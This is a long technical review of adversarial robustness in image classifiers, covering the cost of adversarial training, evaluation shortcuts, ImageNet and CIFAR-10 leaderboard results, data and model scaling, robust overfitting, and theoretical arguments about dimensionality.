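A defence that resists only targeted attacks is less convincing than one that also resists untargeted attacks, as Engstrom and colleagues point out. Athalye and colleagues had reasonably recommended targeted attacks because ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, including dog breeds that people struggle to tell apart, and an attack that swaps one breed for a similar one shows little. But they meant this as a standard for attackers, for whom hitting a chosen target is stronger evidence of success.

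### What the attack steps cost

The studies in this section all used attacks with few steps to save computation. Each attack step adds a forward and backward pass to every training update, so 10-step training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. Ordinary training for 100 epochs (runs through the whole set) takes 128 million forward passes and as many backward passes. Adversarial training with 10 attack steps takes 1.4 billion of each, so a job that would have taken one day takes eleven.

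The same multiplier applies on CIFAR-10, but ordinary training there takes very little computation. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images. If the same convolutional network processed both at full size, one epoch on ImageNet would take roughly 1,200 times as much computation. Real ImageNet networks avoid some of this computation by shrinking the image in their first layers.

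Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines, even though they trained with single-step attacks on only half of each batch. For PGD training, Kannan and colleagues used 53 workers, including three backups, with one P100 graphics card each, and the network took about six days to converge. That comes to more than 300 card-days for a network with 3.9% robust accuracy at 16/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

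Two methods that need less computation became popular. "Free" adversarial training uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, so the trainer updates the network and the perturbation together. "Fast" adversarial training goes back to a single step but starts it from a random point within the budget. Croce and colleagues' RobustBench leaderboard includes a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, trained by the fast method. At 4/255 it has 55.6% clean and 26.2% robust accuracy. Two other adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the list have 62.6% and 64.0% clean accuracy, and 29.2% and 35.0% robust accuracy. The fast method therefore seems to lower robust accuracy by three to nine points and clean accuracy by seven to eight, although the three networks also differ in other details of their training.

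The number of steps has mattered less with newer networks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained the same small network for 50 epochs, reaching a robust accuracy at 4/255 of 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 points for the small network and 0.14 for a larger one. They concluded that two steps were a good compromise.

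Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from 2016. Singh and colleagues used a fixed budget of 4/255, while Kurakin and colleagues had trained at budgets of up to 16/255. Over a shorter distance the loss is closer to a straight line, so one step should land nearer the worst case. Singh and colleagues also had a better attack and started with a network that had already learned to classify ordinary images.

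Single-step training can still fail unnoticed. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a case at 4/255, in a family of networks called XCiT. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the largest network scored 52.2% and the next largest 51.5%, as expected. Under AutoAttack, the largest scored only 43.8%, below the smaller network's 45.2%, so testing only with 10-step PGD would have led to choosing the less robust network. Retraining the largest network with two steps raised its AutoAttack score to 47.6%.

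Training on smaller images also reduces computation. Wang and colleagues did most of their training on 112×112-pixel images with a single attack step, then finished with a short period at 224×224 with three steps. Shrinking the images cut computation by about three quarters, and robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by only two points, from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final period, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

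### How cost weakens the tests

Testing a defence also takes many passes per image, and researchers cut corners here too.

Croce and colleagues test CIFAR-10 models on all 10,000 test images, but ImageNet models on only 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. A score near 60% on 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The top two ImageNet models in the leaderboard's published tables score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images.

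Other groups use more images but a weaker attack. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports results on the whole validation set, using 40 steps of PGD. Singh and colleagues used a single attack for experiments that needed many tests, and estimated that its scores were within one or two points of AutoAttack's. The difference was larger in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), where one network scored 33.2% against 20 steps of PGD and 28.8% against AutoAttack, both at 4/255. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the score by only a quarter of a point, so most of the gap came from the other kinds of attack in AutoAttack.

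Kannan and colleagues tested only against targeted attacks, and this practice persisted for a while. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* notes that a well-known 2019 study by Xie and Yuille also used targeted attacks, and that untargeted attacks, which are now common, are harder to defend against. Scores from 2018 and 2019 are therefore not comparable with later ones, which also used different budgets.

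The computation needed for adversarial training can also make a defence look worse than it is, because researchers stop training early. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* limited its ImageNet runs to 10 epochs to save time, and got 38.6% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 with Swin-B, a type of vision transformer. Singh and colleagues list two other groups' results with the same network and perturbation size: 48.1% after 90 epochs and 56.2% after 300. The three groups' methods differed in other ways, so longer training doesn't account for the whole 18-point difference. When Singh and colleagues changed only the training length, from 50 epochs to 300, their small networks gained 2 to 6 points.

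The choice of test images also matters. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers often test ImageNet defences on a subset they choose themselves. To see how much this could affect results, the team downloaded about a million recent Flickr photographs, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, and kept the 43% that three ordinary networks all labelled correctly. They used these to build a set of images that are hard to attack, and compared it with a set that is easy to attack.

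The table shows a ResNet's accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), with and without two defences that clean the image first. BaRT applies a random series of transformations, and ResUpNet repairs the image's brightness channel.

| Defence | Easy-to-attack images | Hard-to-attack images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.9% |
| BaRT | 4.1% | 57.2% |
| ResUpNet | 14.0% | 83.9% |

ResUpNet looks nearly useless on one set and very good on the other. An undefended network does better on the hard-to-attack images than either defence does on the easy-to-attack ones. Pestana and colleagues chose the two sets to be extreme, so an ordinary subset would distort the result much less. They also did not test adversarial training. RobustBench reduces the problem by testing every ImageNet model on the same 5,000 images. This makes the ranking fairer, although a different 5,000 could still shift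 all the scores up or down.

### Where ImageNet robustness stands

By 2022 most researchers had settled on untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget that Kurakin and Kannan had used. This easier test accounts for only part of the apparent progress since 2018. At 4/255, the network from 2016 scored at most 7.5% against a simple attack of about five steps. The networks below faced AutoAttack, a stronger attack, at the same budget.

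| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | – | 76.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, fast training | 2020 | 55.6% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, best on the leaderboard | 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 2023 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L with MIMIR | 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ViT-g with AdvXL | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

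Much of the gain up to 2023 came from better training on the same 1.28 million images. Singh and colleagues started with a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and replaced its first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a short stack of overlapping convolutions called a convolutional stem. With 50 epochs of basic adversarial training, it had 37.6% robust accuracy at 4/255. They then made three changes in turn:

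1. Starting from a network already trained on unaltered images raised it to 42.2%.
2. Heavy data augmentation, such as blending and cropping training images, raised it to 47.5%.
3. Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it to 49.5%.

The order mattered because heavy augmentation made training fail altogether when a ConvNeXt started from random weights. *RobustART* (2021) had reported a similar problem with a vision transformer, where attacked images combined with augmentation were too difficult for the model to fit. Some of the early reports that adversarial training "doesn't work" on ImageNet may therefore reflect flawed training recipes. Singh and colleagues gained their 12 points without extra labelled images or a larger network.

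*MIMIR* (2023), which tops the leaderboard's published ImageNet table, also gives the network a better starting point by training it to fill in hidden parts of images before training it to classify attacked ones. The table's newest entries date from 2024, and it does not include the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reported with their method, AdvXL.

AdvXL set its record mainly by using a larger network and more training data. Its largest network has about a billion parameters, five times as many as the previous record holder. Wang and colleagues trained it first on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, and then on ImageNet. Because web images have no class labels, they trained the network to match each attacked image to its caption. With a smaller network and only ImageNet, the same method reached 52.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. That is no better than the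 result Singh and colleagues got with the same type of network, which reached 54.7% under the harder AutoAttack.

The largest run took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the small images and weak early attacks. Runs of this kind still need thousands of card-days. The network also had 70.4% robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, which it had never trained on. The best earlier network trained only for the ℓ∞ norm had 56.2%.

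Adversarial training has usually lowered clean accuracy. XCiT-L12 has 82.7% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 73.8% with adversarial training. AdvXL's 83.9% is higher than both, but a network of that size trained on that much data would presumably score higher still without adversarial training.

The best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has 73.7% robust accuracy, only 14 points more than the best ImageNet network, but it was tested at a perturbation budget of 8/255 instead of 4/255. Singh and colleagues showed how much the budget matters when they tested a larger ConvNeXt, trained at 4/255, at several budgets. Its robust accuracy fell from 66.9% at 2/255 to 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

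They also trained this network for another 25 epochs at 8/255, then adapted it to three smaller datasets and tested it at 8/255 on each, which allows a fairer comparison. One dataset was Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs in 102 classes.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 93.6% | 58.2% |
| Flowers-102 | 224×224 | 102 | 84.0% | 54.8% |
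| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 74.8% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet | 224×224 | 1,000 | 71.7% | 33.2% |

With the same type of network and budget, the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is 25 points. Image size doesn't explain the order of the four datasets. Flowers-102 has images as large as ImageNet's but scores close to CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-100 has images as small as CIFAR-10's but scores about the same as ImageNet.

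## Why does robustness need more data and larger models than accuracy does?

CIFAR-100 is about as hard to defend as ImageNet even though its images are tiny. One possible reason is that it has only 600 images of each kind of object. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a dataset can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robustness. The proof covers only simple artificial data. Experiments suggest that photographs behave similarly, since robust accuracy kept rising as researchers added training images and enlarged their networks.

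### The Gaussian model

The artificial data has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The average member of class +1 is a list of d numbers called θ, and the average member of class −1 is −θ. Each input is its class average plus noise:

x = y · θ + σ · noise

Here y is the label, and the noise on each value is Gaussian (a bell curve) with size σ. The values in θ are typically about 1 in size, while σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d, the number of values per input. When d is large, the noise can therefore hide the signal in any single value.

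A learner that has seen just one labelled example can classify new inputs with 99% accuracy by using the example as a template. The learner multiplies each value of the template by the matching value of the new input, adds up the products, and takes the sign of the total. On average, each product moves the total by about 1 in the right direction. Over d values these contributions add up to about d, while the noise mostly cancels and grows only as σ²√d. If σ² is a small enough multiple of √d, the noise rarely changes the sign of the total.

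An attacker can defeat the template by moving every value by ε in the harmful direction, because these changes all add up. Each one shifts the total by ε times the size of the template's value, which is about σ because the template is mostly noise. The whole attack shifts the total by about ε·σ·d, so it succeeds once ε exceeds roughly 1/σ. The learner can respond by averaging n examples into the template, which divides its noise by √n. Leaving out constants, the attack then fails if

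ε · σ / √n < 1, which means n > ε²σ²

Since σ² is about √d, the learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many are enough for any ε up to 1/4.

They also proved that no other learner can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any classifier gets roughly half the attacked inputs wrong, however large the model and however long the training. The proof works like this:

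1. The attacker estimates the class average from the same n examples. If the examples are few and noisy, the best estimate, m, has only small values.
2. Given those examples, a new input from class +1 is equally likely to lie in any direction around m, and a new input from class −1 in any direction around −m. The two clouds of possible inputs have the same shape.
3. If no value in m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every input of class +1 and add m to every input of class −1.
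4. Both clouds now have their centre at zero, so nobody can tell them apart.

The attacker needs only one perturbation per class, and it works against every classifier that learned from those examples, so attacks transfer between classifiers even in this simple data.

The square root of d is 28 for an MNIST digit (784 values), 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072) and 388 for an ImageNet photograph (150,528). Because the theorem leaves its constants unknown, these figures can be used to compare datasets but not to calculate how many images each one needs. If the datasets differed only in the number of values per image, ImageNet would need about 7 times as many examples as CIFAR-10 and 14 times as many as MNIST for the same ε.

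MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than that, and the formula fits MNIST poorly. At the usual values of ε, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, ε²√d is 46 times as large for MNIST, yet MNIST is far easier to defend. Part of this mismatch comes from units, since ε in the theorem is relative to the size of the class averages. But Schmidt and colleagues also had a better explanation.

### Binary data

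In the second model, every value is either +1 or −1, like a pixel in a black-and-white picture. Each class has its own pattern of +1s and −1s, and an input matches its class's pattern at each position with probability ½ + τ. One example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy, provided τ is at least a constant divided by the fourth root of d. If that constant were 1, a 784-value input would need to match its pattern at about 69% of positions.

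A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted values, still needs on the order of √d examples to resist changes about as large as τ. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs only one example as long as ε is below 1, because no change can then flip a value's sign and rounding undoes the whole attack. Two kinds of data can therefore be equally easy to classify and still differ by a factor of √d in how many examples robustness takes.

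Rounding also protects real handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. To test whether it also reduces the training data needed, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters. Each outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, which is ε for one filter and 1 − ε for the other. They trained the network on subsets of MNIST of different sizes and found that it needed significantly fewer digits to reach a given robust accuracy with the filters. At a budget of 0.1, adding the filters brought the results close to the best then known, with no other change to the network or its training. On CIFAR-10 the filters made no significant difference.

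### Training images and test images

Schmidt and colleagues also adversarially trained ordinary networks and compared their accuracy on training and test images. On MNIST, the network reached about 90% robust accuracy, with only a small gap between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified essentially all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. It correctly classified about 87% of the test images that had not been attacked.

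The CIFAR-10 network was therefore large enough, and trained thoroughly enough, to resist attacks on photographs it had seen, but its robustness didn't carry over to new ones. This is good evidence that a network of that kind could be robust on photographs, and it is what we would expect if 5,000 training images per class were too few.

A better test is to vary the number of images. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and kept the best network for each subset and attack budget. On all three datasets, networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. SVHN was the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training images. Its clean accuracy levelled off early, while robust accuracy kept rising as the training set grew.

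None of this proves that the √d formula applies to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may have much less noise than their model. The lower bound also applies only to learners that must cope with almost any θ, so a learner that starts with some knowledge of the classes can learn from less data. Convolutional networks have some of this knowledge built in, because their design is based on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Xiong and colleagues add that most studies vary one property of the data at a time, although the properties are hard to separate. For example, reducing the number of values in an image can also push the classes closer together.

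### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point, more adversarial training kept improving a network's robustness on the training images but reduced it on the test images. They called this robust overfitting. Most other neural networks can train for as long as the budget allows without getting worse on new images.

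On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose briefly to 56.8% soon after the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The table compares peak and final robust accuracy for four datasets under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
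| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

Robust accuracy fell by far the most on ImageNet, and the drop was even larger under ℓ2 attacks, from 37.0% to 5.2%. However, the final ImageNet figure in the table varied by about nine points over the last few epochs. The best figures are also slightly inflated, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the best checkpoint.

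The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from before its robust accuracy began to fall. Early stopping matched the gains reported for several years of newer methods. The popular TRADES method, for example, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a clear improvement on plain adversarial training at the time. Rice and colleagues found that this result relied on an early version of the network. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, while plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the result TRADES had originally reported.

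None of the many other remedies tried did better than early stopping. These included smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, and training images with patches cut out or with two pictures blended together. Changing the size of the network didn't prevent overfitting either. The only partial exception was adding unlabelled images to the training set. Results then varied wildly from epoch to epoch, but the best versions of the network were more robust than early stopping alone could make them, which is further evidence of a shortage of data.

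Singh and colleagues' later ImageNet results seem to conflict with this, since longer training made their small networks more robust. They may have delayed the overfitting by using heavy augmentation or by starting from networks that already classified ordinary images well. Rice and colleagues had found augmentation less useful, but they tested different kinds and did not try them starting from such networks.

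### The law of robustness

The case for larger models rests partly on a theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). The theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of straight-line distance between inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. If L is 10, an attacker must move a cat picture by at least 0.1 to bring the output down to 0. If L is 1, the attacker must move it by at least 1.

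For a model with p parameters that closely fits n training examples of d values each, the law is roughly

L ≥ √( n · d / p )

A model needs only about n parameters to fit n examples, but L is then at least about √d. To keep L near 1, the model needs about n·d parameters, or d times as many. For MNIST, with 60,000 training digits of 784 values, that is 47 million. The outline of the proof is short:

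1. Take one smooth function and test it on random inputs with random labels of +1 or −1. When inputs have many values, a smooth function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so it rarely outputs both +1 and −1. The chance that it fits a typical example is about e^(−d/L²).
2. The chance that it fits all n examples is about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions.
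4. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most e^(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging that condition gives the law.

The first step depends on an assumption called isoperimetry, which holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem also covers mixtures of distributions that each satisfy it, and Bubeck and Sellke think the assumption is reasonable for real data too. They also assume that the labels are partly random and that the model fits the training labels more closely than it could without memorising some of this noise. Without noise, a small, smooth and perfectly accurate model might exist.

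Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a passage they call highly speculative. Since neighbouring pixels are closely related, they replaced d with an "effective dimension", the number of ways images really vary. For MNIST they took this to be between 15 and 150, which gives a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law fits these results better than the old rule of one parameter per example, but still only loosely.

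"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that people had trained robustly had 0.1 to 1 billion. It suggests that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. The estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension of the images, which the paper assumes is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 or so values in an image. The paper also cites a measurement of about 40, which, with 14 million images, would lower the requirement to about 600 million parameters. The larger robust networks already had that many. We can't use the law to tell whether ImageNet networks are too small until someone measures the effective dimension more precisely.

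The law also has more basic limits. It covers ℓ2 distance, while most of the experiments use ℓ∞. It sets a minimum model size for robustness, but a model of that size may still not be robust. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work on random features models, a simplified type of network that stays non-robust at any size. Stopping training before the model fits the noise also avoids the law's conclusion, and Bubeck and Sellke cite Rice and colleagues' results as confirmation.

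Later work has tested how much this result depends on its assumptions. Peter proved that the same √(nd/p) rate holds when the data has heavier tails, when the examples depend on one another in certain ways, and, for one measure of smoothness, when the model has many outputs, as a classifier with many classes does. The isoperimetry assumption matters much more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it, and the minimum for L falls to about √(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough for a smooth fit. The paper also gives a bound of n^(1/d), which doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but for MNIST's 60,000 digits of 784 values each, this is only 1.01.

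That paper's heading "Big data hurts robust interpolation" and Schmidt and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding can both be true. When a model of fixed size has to fit more noisy labels, its output must change more sharply between them, so its Lipschitz constant rises. Schmidt and colleagues measured accuracy on new inputs, which improves as the model learns each class more accurately. Together, the results suggest that the model should grow along with the dataset.

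Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the smoothness of a model that fits its training data and its robust accuracy on test data "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made some progress on it by showing that if a sufficiently smooth model fits noisy training labels too closely, its robust error must be higher on new data than on the training data. This resembles robust overfitting, but the result doesn't predict how robust a network of a given size will be.

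### Unlabelled and synthetic images

Adding data improves robustness, as we would expect if a shortage of data limits it. The added images don't need labels, because a robust network has to give the same answer for an image and its altered versions, and a trainer can check this without knowing the right answer.

On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, two methods from 2019 that used unlabelled images score 59.5% and 56.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while Mądry and colleagues' original network scores 44.0%. Not all of that gain comes from the data, since Rice and colleagues' network scores 53.4% with early stopping and no extra images.

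To make the effect of data easier to see, all the results below use the same type of network, WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 267 million parameters.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.1% |
| Extra images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 65.9% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 64.2% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 66.1% |
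| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 70.7% |

The first two results come from the same paper, so the extra images probably account for most of the gain of almost nine points. The other training methods differ in more ways, but the best result used half as many synthetic images as the 2021 record, which suggests that image quality matters as well as the number of images.

Network size helps too. With the same 100 million synthetic images, a small ResNet-18 scored 58.5%, a medium WideResNet 63.4%, and WideResNet-70-16 66.1%.

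The success of synthetic images does not fit the theory perfectly. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every way of using the original examples, including training a generator on them and then learning from its images. If a generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can raise robust accuracy, those images contained useful information that adversarial training had failed to extract. Some of the apparent shortage of data is therefore a weakness of the training method.

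### Scaling laws and the 90% ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

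loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

Researchers can use such a formula to decide how to divide extra computation between network size and dataset size. With good synthetic images, a tenfold increase in computation should go into a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst image generator, the network grew 5.4 times and the dataset 1.9 times, because adding more poor images helps little.

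By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size, with 79 million parameters, on more images. For the same computation, the smaller network reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder.

Their largest run reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy, and it still leads the RobustBench list. It used 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, but beat the previous record by only three points.

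Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect synthetic images. They estimate that human performance is also about 90%, and that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, equivalent to running 25,000 high-end graphics cards for 3,000 years. Their record run took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates to about a billion times more computation than they used to train any model, and better algorithms could change it completely.

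The human figure comes from a small study. AutoAttack had made the best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to classify these altered images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have recognised all 7,371 altered images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid, either because no object was recognisable or because the picture now looked like something other than its label. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

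CIFAR-10 robustness is somewhat better than the leaderboard implies, because 100% was never possible at this budget. But the network still scores 17 points below people on the valid images. The estimate of human accuracy is also rough, because it comes from only three researchers and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. They also made mistakes on the original photographs, although their accuracy was 25 points higher on those.

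### Data and model size beyond CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues studied one small dataset and one family of networks, and note that the scaling laws need testing on others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers a much wider range, with 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tested them on ImageNet pictures with shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, damage such as blur, or a different artistic style.

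The study measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after they are altered. This rate was on average 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. But the larger models also tended to have more training data. When the researchers separated the two effects, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of ten times as many parameters fell only to 12.5 points.

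Data quality may matter more than these averages suggest. DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%. The SigLIP models were trained on about 155 times as much data but did slightly worse. Many models trained on loosely filtered web images did worse than expected from the size of their datasets.

These figures can't be compared with robust accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, because none of the attacks searched for the worst possible change to an image. The researchers left gradient-based attacks to future work. A model can accurately classify images with odd colours and artistic styles and still fail against PGD. For worst-case attacks on ImageNet, the best evidence still comes from AdvXL, the method of Wang and colleagues. Its record run used both more data and a larger network, so the effect of each can't be separated.

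## Why do more pixels and more classes make defence harder?

ImageNet has far larger images than CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes, and researchers have blamed both for its low robust accuracy. The best-known arguments about pixels are theorems on high-dimensional space that rest on assumptions photographs don't meet. Experiments still show that trained networks get easier to fool as their images get larger, but this looks more like a weakness of the networks and their training than an unavoidable result of geometry. The evidence on classes is more direct. Adding classes usually lowers robust accuracy, though how much depends heavily on which classes are added.

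### A linear score

The simplest argument about pixels uses a linear classifier, whose score for an image is w·x, the weighted sum of its d values. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does the most damage to a cat picture by moving every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by

ε · ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| )

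If w has an ℓ2 length of 1 and its weights are all the same size, each weight has size 1/√d and the sizes add up to √d. The attacker can therefore lower the score by ε√d. With ε = 8/255, this is about 0.9 for an MNIST digit (784 values), 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072) and 12.2 for an ImageNet photograph (150,528). The total grows because the attacker can change each value by the same amount in a larger image, which has more values, and every change lowers the score.

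This example leaves out the useful signal, which also grows with resolution. Suppose each value in a typical cat picture leans towards "cat" by an amount s. These contributions add up as the attacker's do, so the score before the attack is s√d. The attack succeeds if ε√d is larger than s√d, which is true whenever ε is larger than s, whatever the number of pixels. Extra pixels help the attacker only if the classifier gives them weight and they carry less signal than the others.

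*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a similar objection, that the budget an attacker needs depends on the image's distance from the decision boundary, so a small fixed budget may not be enough. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) adds that linear models are not vulnerable to adversarial examples on some classes of images, and proposes a different cause. If images hardly vary in some direction, a boundary can tilt along that direction and pass very close to them without reducing accuracy. Large photographs have many such directions, because neighbouring pixels are nearly alike. Xiong and colleagues describe a related result that traces the vulnerability of neural networks to the gap between the number of values in an image and the much smaller number of ways images vary.

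### Concentration of measure

A second group of arguments uses concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the space. If the other classes fill such a region, nearly every image has an adversarial example nearby, wherever the classifier's boundaries lie.

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of dimension using artificial data. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After 50 million training points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a search using a version of PGD that stayed on the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With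 fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no mistakes.

They also proved a limit. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The mistakes stay furthest from the other points when they form a round cap at one pole. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface has to reach nearly that far. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is 2.3, which limits the average distance to 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million only raises Φ⁻¹ to 5.2.

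The limit applies only to models that make mistakes, and a model can avoid mistakes on this data. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, better suited to spheres, on the same 50 million points, and it had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on only one million points, it did have them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres, based on distances between points. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, about 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and about 1.64 if one is on each. Linking every pair whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated.

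Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that also covers classifiers with no errors. Their images are points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. For one class, say cats, the proof goes as follows:

1. The classifier labels at most half of the cube "cat". With more than two classes, this is true of nearly every class.
2. The other labels therefore fill at least half of the cube. Whatever shape that region has, nearly all of the cube lies within a short distance ε of it.
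3. The points that are further away, where a cat picture would be safe, have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²) / (2πε).
4. The density of cat pictures is nowhere more than U times what it would be if they were spread evenly over the cube. The share of cat pictures that are safe is therefore at most U times that volume.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a typo in the published theorem, and the exponent here includes that correction.

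If the images are spread evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of them are misclassified or have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 1. That distance stays the same as the number of pixels grows, while the cube gets bigger. A change of that size, spread equally over a whole image, alters each value by about 9/255 in an MNIST digit but by less than 1/255 in an ImageNet photograph.

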